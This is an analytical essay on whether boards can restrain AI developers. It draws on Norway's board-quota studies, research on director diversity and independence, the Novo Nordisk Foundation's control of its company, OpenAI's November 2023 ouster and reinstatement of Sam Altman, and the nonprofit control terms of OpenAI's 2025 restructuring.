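The supply of good candidates helps explain why the losses were small or absent. Bertrand, Black and colleagues, in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling*, found that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than the women who had served before it. The average share of a board's directors with recent experience as chief executive of a sizeable company barely changed, at about 17%. Eckbo and Ødegaard studied how investors reacted when directors bought shares in their own companies, on the theory that investors follow a purchase if they think the buyer knows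 something. Investors did not react to women's purchases before the quota, but afterwards they reacted about as strongly as they did to men's.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants new kinds of directors on AI boards. The newcomers seem to have learned about their companies fairly quickly, on boards about as small as Anthropic's. But the test suggests only that they learned what the shares were worth, and judging whether a model is dangerous takes different knowledge. Norwegian companies also had tens of thousands of highly educated women to choose from, while experienced AI safety researchers are scarce and many already work for a developer.

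Share prices are an awkward measure of an AI board, because a board that did its job by holding back a profitable model would probably lower the company's value, at least for a while. It matters more whether new directors changed what their companies did.

### Layoffs and profits

Matsa and Miller studied exactly that. They matched 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar companies of three kinds: unlisted ones in Norway, and listed and unlisted ones elsewhere in Scandinavia. They then calculated what economists call a triple difference:

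effect = (change at listed Norwegian companies − change at unlisted Norwegian companies) − (the same gap elsewhere in Scandinavia).

Comparing listed Norwegian companies with unlisted ones removes changes that affected all Norwegian businesses, and subtracting the same gap in other countries removes changes that affected listed companies generally. The remaining difference should be the effect of the quota, provided nothing else affected listed Norwegian companies at the same time.

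Most company decisions, including those on mergers and joint ventures, did not change noticeably, and neither did revenues. But companies became much less likely to cut jobs. The chance that a company would cut its workforce by more than 1% in a given year fell by 25 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 32%. Relative to the comparison companies, labour costs rose by 4.1% of assets and annual operating profits fell by the same amount. Employment rose by an estimated 36%, or about 110 jobs at the median company, but a few outliers inflate this estimate, and methods that give them less weight reduce it by as much as two-thirds.

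An alternative explanation is inexperience. In an earlier version of their paper, Ahern and Dittmar attributed the loss of value to the new directors' youth and lack of senior experience rather than their sex. Matsa and Miller, however, found that layoffs also fell at companies with older and more experienced boards. The effects were strongest at companies that had no women on their boards before the quota. Matsa and Miller think the new directors worked partly by influencing existing managers and partly by choosing like-minded executives.

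The financial crisis is a harder problem because the years after the quota, 2007 to 2009, were also the crisis years, and listed companies may have reacted differently from unlisted ones. Eckbo and colleagues repeated the comparison within Norway with a broader set of companies and found a similar fall in profits for 2003 to 2009. When they extended the period to 2013, the overall effect disappeared. Profits were lower only in 2008, and by 2013 they were significantly higher.

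That undermines the claim that the quota permanently reduced profits, but it mostly doesn't affect the claim about layoffs. A company that keeps its workers through a recession will earn less during the recession and may do better afterwards, because it doesn't have to hire and train new people. Matsa and Miller also checked the previous global recession, before the quota, and found no sign that listed Norwegian companies had handled jobs differently. The pattern could still be a coincidence, since there was only one quota and one crisis. It is still the best evidence from Norway that a change of directors can alter a major decision, in this case at the expense of short-term profit.

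Protecting the public from harm by an AI model would be harder for a board than protecting employees from layoffs. Directors may know some of the employees, and a plan for large layoffs usually reaches the board. The people an AI model might harm are mostly strangers, the harm may be uncertain until it happens, and the board may never see the decision to release the model. None of the Norwegian studies measured harm to people outside the company.

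### Women, experts and independent directors

Studies beyond Norway have much larger samples but give weaker evidence of cause. Post and Byron (2015), in *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance*, combined the results of 140 studies and found a correlation of 0.047 between women's share of a board and accounting profits. Women's share could therefore account for about 0.2% of the variation in profits (the square of the correlation). The correlation with share-market performance was close to zero. Pletzer and colleagues (2015), in *Does Gender Matter?*, combined 20 studies covering about 3,100 companies and found a correlation of 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

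Noland, Moran and Kotschwar (2016), in *Is Gender Diversity Profitable?*, surveyed 21,980 companies in 91 countries and were more positive about women in corporate leadership generally. But they also found only a correlation, which they think could reflect the benefits of not discriminating, and they found no effect from board quotas. This research does not show that putting more women on a board will raise profits or ruin the company.

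The evidence on oversight is a little more promising. Post and Byron found that boards with more women monitored management somewhat more. Matsa and Miller cite a 2009 study by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira that linked women directors to closer monitoring and possibly to lower company value.

Studies disagree about how board diversity affects risk-taking. Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff (2016), in *Women on Board*, found that women directors had no effect on the riskiness of a company's shares after allowing for the possibility that safer companies appoint more women. Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, measured diversity more broadly, combining sex with traits such as age, ethnicity and education. To test causation, they used differences in how easily companies could recruit diverse directors from elsewhere. Companies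 with more diverse boards had less volatile shares, mainly because they adopted more cautious financial policies, and they also spent more on research and development.

That combination would have both benefits and drawbacks for an AI developer. Volatility is a risk to investors, and a board can reduce it by borrowing less even as the company trains more powerful models. A finding that diverse boards are "less risky" in this sense does not show whether they would be more careful with a dangerous product.

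Some advocates argue that studies find so little effect because most boards have too few women for them to have any influence. For *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards*, Kramer, Konrad and Erkut (2006) interviewed 50 women directors and a smaller number of chief executives and company secretaries. Many said that colleagues ignored a lone woman or treated her as a token, and that having two women was an improvement. The interviewees thought that with three, having women on the board became normal and the women could raise awkward subjects more freely.

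The mechanism is plausible, and it might apply to any minority on a board, including the two AI safety researchers among the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors. The threshold of three is less certain. Interviews can show how directors felt about their influence but not whether the company acted differently. Three women are also half of a six-person board but a quarter of a twelve-person board, so a threshold set as a number differs from one set as a share. In Matsa and Miller's sample, the average number of women on a board of about six rose from 1.1 to 2.3. If the quota did reduce layoffs, many companies made different decisions with fewer than three women on their boards.

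The women who joined boards under Norway's quota were also younger than the men already there and had different careers, so the quota changed more than the sex of directors. American stock exchange rules offer a cleaner test of independence. In the early 2000s the exchanges began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, which forced some companies to change their boards but not others. Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, found that the companies that had to change became more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Of the three qualities, independence therefore has the clearest evidence that it causes tougher oversight.

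In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found that adding outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to get and worsened it when information was hard to get. A frontier AI developer is surely among the companies where it is hard to get, since directors need a specialist's background to judge its safety tests.

Research on bankers suggests that directors push companies towards what they know. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) found in *Financial Expertise of Directors* that companies raised more outside funding after commercial bankers joined their boards. Much of the extra money went to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which suited lenders more than shareholders. If directors do have this effect, a safety researcher with a vote should push a company towards safety, and the bank executives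 who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards may make it easier for OpenAI to raise money. Nobody has tested whether safety researchers have this effect, because so few have sat on a company's board.

The United States has moved away from using listing rules to diversify boards. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule that required listed companies to publish figures on their directors' diversity and, if they had too few directors from under-represented groups, to explain why.

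### How a Danish foundation controls a company

The Danish evidence concerns who chooses the directors. An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. It has no shareholders of its own, so nobody can buy it, and its board must follow the purposes in its founding documents. Such foundations control Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk, and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Of the three, Novo Nordisk is most like an AI developer in its dependence on research and its recent rapid growth.

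The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds shares in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The drugmaker has two share classes, and for the same face value, an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, and investors trade the B shares in Copenhagen and New York.

The A shares make up 24.07% of the company's capital. Counting each of them ten times gives

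(10 × 24.07) ÷ (10 × 24.07 + 75.93) = 76% of the votes.

Novo Holdings also owns a few B shares, which brings its total to 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. The foundation's articles, which a Danish public authority has approved, forbid it to sell the A shares or give up the difference in voting rights between A and B shares. Its majority of the votes lets the foundation choose every director whom shareholders elect. It usually can't change the company's articles alone, because that takes two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the capital at the meeting. Employees elect the other directors, currently four out of twelve.

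This arrangement also lets a company raise a lot of money while the foundation keeps control. Novo Nordisk could sell enough new B shares to grow its capital to more than two and a half times its present size before the foundation lost its majority of votes, and by then the foundation would own only about a tenth of the company. A nonprofit with ordinary shares would lose control much sooner. This may be the most useful detail of the Danish model for AI developers, which have to raise enormous sums.

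Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has done much of the research on how foundation-owned companies fare. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, changed their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. An earlier study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004), found that listed companies under foundation control did no worse for investors than other listed companies, even though standard theory predicts waste when nobody with a personal stake is watching the managers.

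The long survival of foundation-owned companies is limited evidence. A founder with a failing company has little reason to set up a foundation to own it, so these companies may have been stronger from the beginning. And if a company disappears from the records when another company buys it, one that nobody can buy will survive longer almost by definition. Most importantly, a company can last a century and make good profits without ever giving up any profit for its mission. The studies show that foundation ownership is compatible with success, but not how a foundation chooses when the mission conflicts with profit.

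### Novo Nordisk's new board

In autumn 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes more forcefully than ever before. Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company because of Wegovy, but then lost ground to Eli Lilly in the United States, and its shares fell by more than 40% during 2025. In May the foundation pushed for the chief executive to leave early. His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced 9,000 job cuts (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

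The foundation then sought to change the board. The directors, chaired by Helge Lund, offered to add some people with new skills and keep some current directors for continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that the board would call a special shareholders' meeting because the foundation controlled most of the votes. Seven of the eight shareholder-elected directors would leave.

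At the meeting on 14 November, just over three weeks later, the foundation installed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for many years. No one had held both chairs before, and some investors objected that this gave one person too much power, according to Gronholt-Pedersen (2025). Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, The Financial Express (2025) reported. The foundation held 77% of the votes, so it would have won even if every other investor had voted against it.

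After the meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. By the spring of 2026, five of eight did. American research on independent directors would suggest that a board with few of them is less able to challenge its chair, although a chair who used to be chief executive knows where to look for problems.

The foundation's stated reasons for replacing the board were almost entirely commercial. It criticised the old board for being slow to see how the US market was changing and too cautious about replacing management. Its two objectives for Sørensen were to help the new managers regain "growth momentum" and to find a permanent chair, neither of which concerns patients or research (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

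The foundation could fairly reply that business is part of its mission. The first of its four purposes is to provide a stable basis for its companies' commercial and research activities, and the other three involve supporting medical research, diabetes hospitals and humanitarian causes. Its grants also depend partly on how well Novo Holdings does, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, so its wish to fund research gives it good reason to want Novo Nordisk to sell more drugs. BioSpace reported that Novo Holdings' assets lost value in 2025, which Novo Holdings blamed on the fall in Novo Nordisk's shares.

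The foundation clearly had legal power over the company and was willing to use it, and its decision survived investors' complaints. But it used that power to remove directors it considered too slow, in support of a chief executive who was already cutting costs and chasing growth, so overruling the board did not constrain management. The episode shows that a nonprofit owner can replace a board within weeks, but gives no reason to think it will do so for the sake of people outside the company.

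Restraining an AI developer would also meet more resistance. Sørensen had management's support, and a drug company keeps its patents and factories if its scientists leave, whereas an AI developer's researchers can take much of their knowledge to a competitor. The OpenAI Foundation has the same financial incentive as its Danish counterpart. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so ordering a costly delay on safety grounds would reduce the value of the asset that funds its charity.

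## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had management's support when it replaced its company's directors. Two years earlier, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had tried to remove Sam Altman, a chief executive whom most of the staff supported. They dismissed him on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday night he was set to return and three of the four directors responsible were set to leave. Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave sworn accounts of the episode in 2025 and 2026, so outsiders know much more about this decision than about most decisions by AI companies' boards.

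### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, benefits all of humanity. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later the chief scientist, testified that by 2017 the founders had realised they would "need a big computer", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). In 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary to raise the money for this.

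OpenAI's "capped-profit" subsidiary limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. If the stake earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore gave investors no reason to want less profit until they reached it. Later investors had different caps, and Microsoft was not in the first round, as Fortune (2019) reported.

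Any restraint on OpenAI's commercial development had to come from the nonprofit's board. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could not vote on who served. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the for-profit subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

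In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The three independent directors, none of whom held equity, were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Brockman was Altman's ally, so a majority against Altman required all four of the other directors.

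Microsoft and the staff had no votes on the board but had plenty of leverage. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. Many employees owned equity and were waiting to sell some of it in a share sale that, according to news reports, would value OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### Five days in November

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. They wanted him to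 stay as president, but he resigned that day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning.

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" with lawyers, investors and a crisis-communications manager. By Saturday there were reports that the board wanted him back. Sutskever testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

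OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was a fair reading of the directors' duty, though staff were bound to dislike it. Sutskever agreed that her claim might be true in extreme circumstances, but "definitely" not in these.

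On Sunday the 19th the directors replaced Murati, who now wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. They said publicly that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages that night, and in one she told him things were going "very bad".

On Monday the 20th Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and much of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's employees then published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all of them. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700, while Field counts more than 750, probably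 because people kept signing. The signatories included Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier.

Late on Tuesday the 21st, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, an economist and former US treasury secretary.

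### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, found in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. The review also found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to the decision, as 9to5Mac (2024) reported. These findings contradicted many people's initial assumption that the directors had seen something dangerous in OpenAI's research or wanted to slow the company down.

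According to OpenAI, WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI presented this as support for keeping him, but it is weak support because very few dismissals are mandatory. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported.

The review warrants caution. The departing directors had asked for an investigation of Altman under a board independent of him, but Altman had proposed the new board's members in a text to Nadella and suggested that "bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified that when OpenAI had previously considered Taylor for the board, she worried that he was too deferential to Altman. But Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so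 outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

The directors said they could not supervise a chief executive they didn't believe, and the sworn accounts support this explanation best. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley said the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

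Toner and McCauley had their own reputations to defend, but other witnesses agreed with parts of their account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the entire board had been extremely concerned that nobody consulted it about ChatGPT's release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Murati is a more useful witness because she wanted Altman to stay. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive. She described her concerns as "completely management related". Altman denied being dishonest and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

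The evidence that safety was the reason is weaker. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. One section alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about another executive's view of the company's internal safety review, in a dispute over the model GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati's account. According to VentureBeat, Toner wrote after the dismissal that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

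Still, the safety and trust explanations are more closely related than WilmerHale's wording suggests. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could oversee the commercial business at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A director could worry about what a chief executive would conceal in the future even if no current product was dangerous. The sworn accounts support this limited version of the safety explanation, but they give no support to the idea that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model.

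Altman's allies had another theory about the dismissal. Chris Lehane, his communications adviser, called it a coup by "effective altruists" who had come to see AI as a threat to human existence. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a similar theory by asking Sutskever about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic and about her October 2023 paper praising the company. Sutskever had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner from the board. The merger talks make the theory a little easier to believe. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and disliked the merger, so a plot to help Anthropic can't explain his vote.

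### An interim board of three men

The board lost its only AI researcher, its only AI policy specialist and both of its women. Its three members after the change were men with backgrounds in business and economics.

Critics first objected that the new board had no women. Microsoft had received a non-voting observer's seat, and Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, joked in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the board had room for a Big Tech company but not for a woman. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, wanted directors from outside the United States as well. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, quoted board recruiters who thought the board was also too small and lacked expertise in AI, law and cybersecurity. One of them, Patricia Lenkov, said that the directors must declare their "unequivocal support" for Altman, even though they were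 about to oversee an investigation of him.

OpenAI said that the three were only an initial board. It promised a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience ranging from technology to safety and policy, and Altman said that building a board of diverse perspectives was extremely important. OpenAI kept part of the promise in March 2024, when three women joined, but it did not add a director with technical safety expertise until August.

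Toner and McCauley lost their seats because they had voted against Altman, who demanded that the directors responsible resign. D'Angelo had also voted against Altman but kept his seat, and nobody has fully explained why. One plausible reason is that he was already negotiating over a new board with Altman and Nadella that weekend. The board became all male as a by-product of a fight over who would control the company. Losing directors who had studied AI and were willing to oppose Altman almost certainly made the board less likely to restrain him, but it's hard to say whether losing women had the same effect.

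The nonprofit's directors still had the formal power to choose their own successors, but Altman and OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, helped choose the people who would supervise Altman. The staff also had a say, since they had asked for Taylor by name in their letter.

### Whether the board constrained OpenAI

The board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman, and four directors were willing to use it. Three of them had no money at stake. The fourth, Sutskever, owned equity but testified that he was not worried about losing it. Up to this point, the structure worked as its designers had intended.

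The directors knew much less. For years they had relied on Altman to tell them what the company was doing, and in 2023 they learned more only because two of his senior colleagues came to them in secret. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". A board that relies on executives to take such risks will learn about some problems late and miss others.

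The directors reversed the decision after the response to it, although the law didn't require them to. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four directors. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could have outvoted him, and no investor could remove them. But they would have controlled a company with hardly any employees, while Microsoft would have had the employees, the computers and a licence to the technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes Nadella as saying that if OpenAI collapsed, "it all just doesn't disappear".

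This looks much like the pressure from "superstakeholders" that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, but money wasn't the staff's only motive. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she expected colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he reversed himself to save the company and called it "a Hail Mary". Microsoft's offer thus put pressure even on people who shared the directors' worries, because it meant the likely alternative to Altman's OpenAI was a Microsoft lab with no nonprofit in charge.

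The last condition, that the outcome differ from what management wanted, was not met either. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, though Altman later rejoined, and they had to accept an outside review. But the directors had not asked for any change in OpenAI's products or pace, and there is no sign that the company became more cautious afterwards. During 2024 it disbanded two teams that worked on long-term safety, including one that Sutskever had called "the most important work for the long term". It might have done so even if the board had not dismissed Altman. Campbell, whose team was one of the two, said the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

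### Whether a better dismissal would have held

Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city", and few witnesses defended how the directors carried it out. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". His memo had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he wasn't aware that anyone had followed up. He hadn't spoken to several of the people it named because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". Although he worked with employees every day, he wrongly expected that they wouldn't "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman.

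A more careful board might well have succeeded. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had chosen her to run the company. If she had explained to the staff why she distrusted Altman, many of them might have hesitated to sign. Instead she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and said that they had not followed a process people could trust. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women have a point, since the directors gave Murati very little to defend in public and she kept quiet about her own part.

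But thorough preparation would also have been risky. A full inquiry would have meant interviewing about a dozen people who worked for Altman, and one of them would probably have told him. He could then have organised his allies before the vote rather than after it. Sutskever's change of heart shows how fragile a majority of four of the six directors was. Warning Microsoft would have given Altman's most powerful supporter time to object. The directors therefore had some reason to act quickly and in secret, but this does not explain why they had no persuasive public account ready on the Friday afternoon.

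Better execution would have helped most with the kind of case the directors had. Employees can accept that a chief executive who misleads the board has to go, especially if a trusted colleague takes over and the share sale goes ahead. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable model would be asking the same employees to give up money, and perhaps their lead over Google, because of a danger that many of them might not believe in. Careful drafting would not remove that conflict. A board that must first win over Microsoft and most of the staff has much less freedom than OpenAI's founding documents gave it, because they gain the most from carrying on.

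## OpenAI's nonprofit control since 2025

In December 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI's board proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company (OpenAI, 2024). The capped-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

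OpenAI wanted the change because it needed money. In 2019 it had expected to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, but by late 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors who could provide that much wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI's structure was designed to keep the board from directly considering investors' interests, and the company now objected to that restriction. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the business would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

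The nonprofit's directors were supposed to object to such a plan, but they had proposed it themselves. That left the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, for what happened next.

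In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, citing its talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general as one reason. It still dropped the caps on investors' profits. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Critics writing for Tech Policy Press argued that OpenAI's mission would play a much weaker role than before. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

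The December plan records what OpenAI's leaders wanted before the reversal, so the reversal is unusually good evidence that they were constrained. But the attorneys general imposed that constraint, and the nonprofit's board was among those subject to it.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the plan and the outcome. The coalition considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal.

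| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profit above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |

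### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

OpenAI made 20 concessions in return for the attorneys general of California and Delaware not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest text of the concessions, and Delaware's terms are nearly the same. A San Francisco court can hear disputes over the California agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

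The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from a share class called Class N. As the only holder of these shares, the Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, amend the governance guidelines, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions.

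The Foundation's board could also vote to give up the Class N shares, and with them the Foundation's control of OpenAI, though it would presumably have to notify the states first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to give up its controlling shares, but OpenAI's nonprofit has no such restriction.

Other shareholders have some power to remove directors too. It takes two-thirds of the votes, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI. If every ordinary share carries one vote, everyone but the Foundation had 74% between them. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, they would have needed

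66.7 ÷ 74 = 90% of all the shares the Foundation did not own.

Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could remove directors for caring too much about the mission. This weakness is small for now, because shareholders could not have removed a director without Microsoft, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects, as directors of any public benefit corporation (PBC) must. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, and OpenAI Group's charter bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the one Delaware law imposes on directors of an ordinary PBC.

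The duty has less force than it first appears, because a director can use the mission of benefiting all of humanity to argue for speed as easily as for caution. In his May 2025 letter, Altman predicted that the good from putting AI in everyone's hands would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". A director who agreed could approve a risky release while considering only the mission. The mission's current wording also doesn't mention safety, and a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) expects this omission to make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety.

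The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the commercial board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

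The committee clearly has legal power over releases, but its power over training is less clear. Although it oversees "model development and deployment", the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release, and a model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Nine people sit on both boards, so the same directors are on both sides of that contract. They must tell California about any material change to it.

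The clauses on directors gave the Foundation a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on its own board. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in both sets of duties, partly from the company's chief compliance officer.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation whatever staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

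The states continue to monitor OpenAI. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. This gives an attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. Some Foundation directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior executives every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

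### What the nonprofit gave up

Before 2025 the nonprofit had the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it, and Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. The board could therefore have decided not to sell AGI if it judged that to be safest or fairest. Not For Private Gain calls the loss of this right "poignant", and it is probably the largest change in principle. The right's practical value is less certain, since the board would have had to tell investors that the product they had paid for was not for sale. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors, which suggests that it might have struggled to hold to such a decision.

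The nonprofit's financial claim also changed. Under the old structure, it was entitled to about 2% of OpenAI's value until investors reached their caps, and everything above the caps. It now has about a quarter of the value, however large the company becomes. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but the old one was better if AGI produces profits beyond anything investors have seen, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

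New investment has since reduced the 26%. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment, in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The total reached $122 billion in March. If all of it bought new shares, the Foundation's stake became

26% × 730 ÷ (730 + 122) = 22.3%,

which was worth about $190 billion. The smaller share was worth more than the original $130 billion because the company's value had risen so much.

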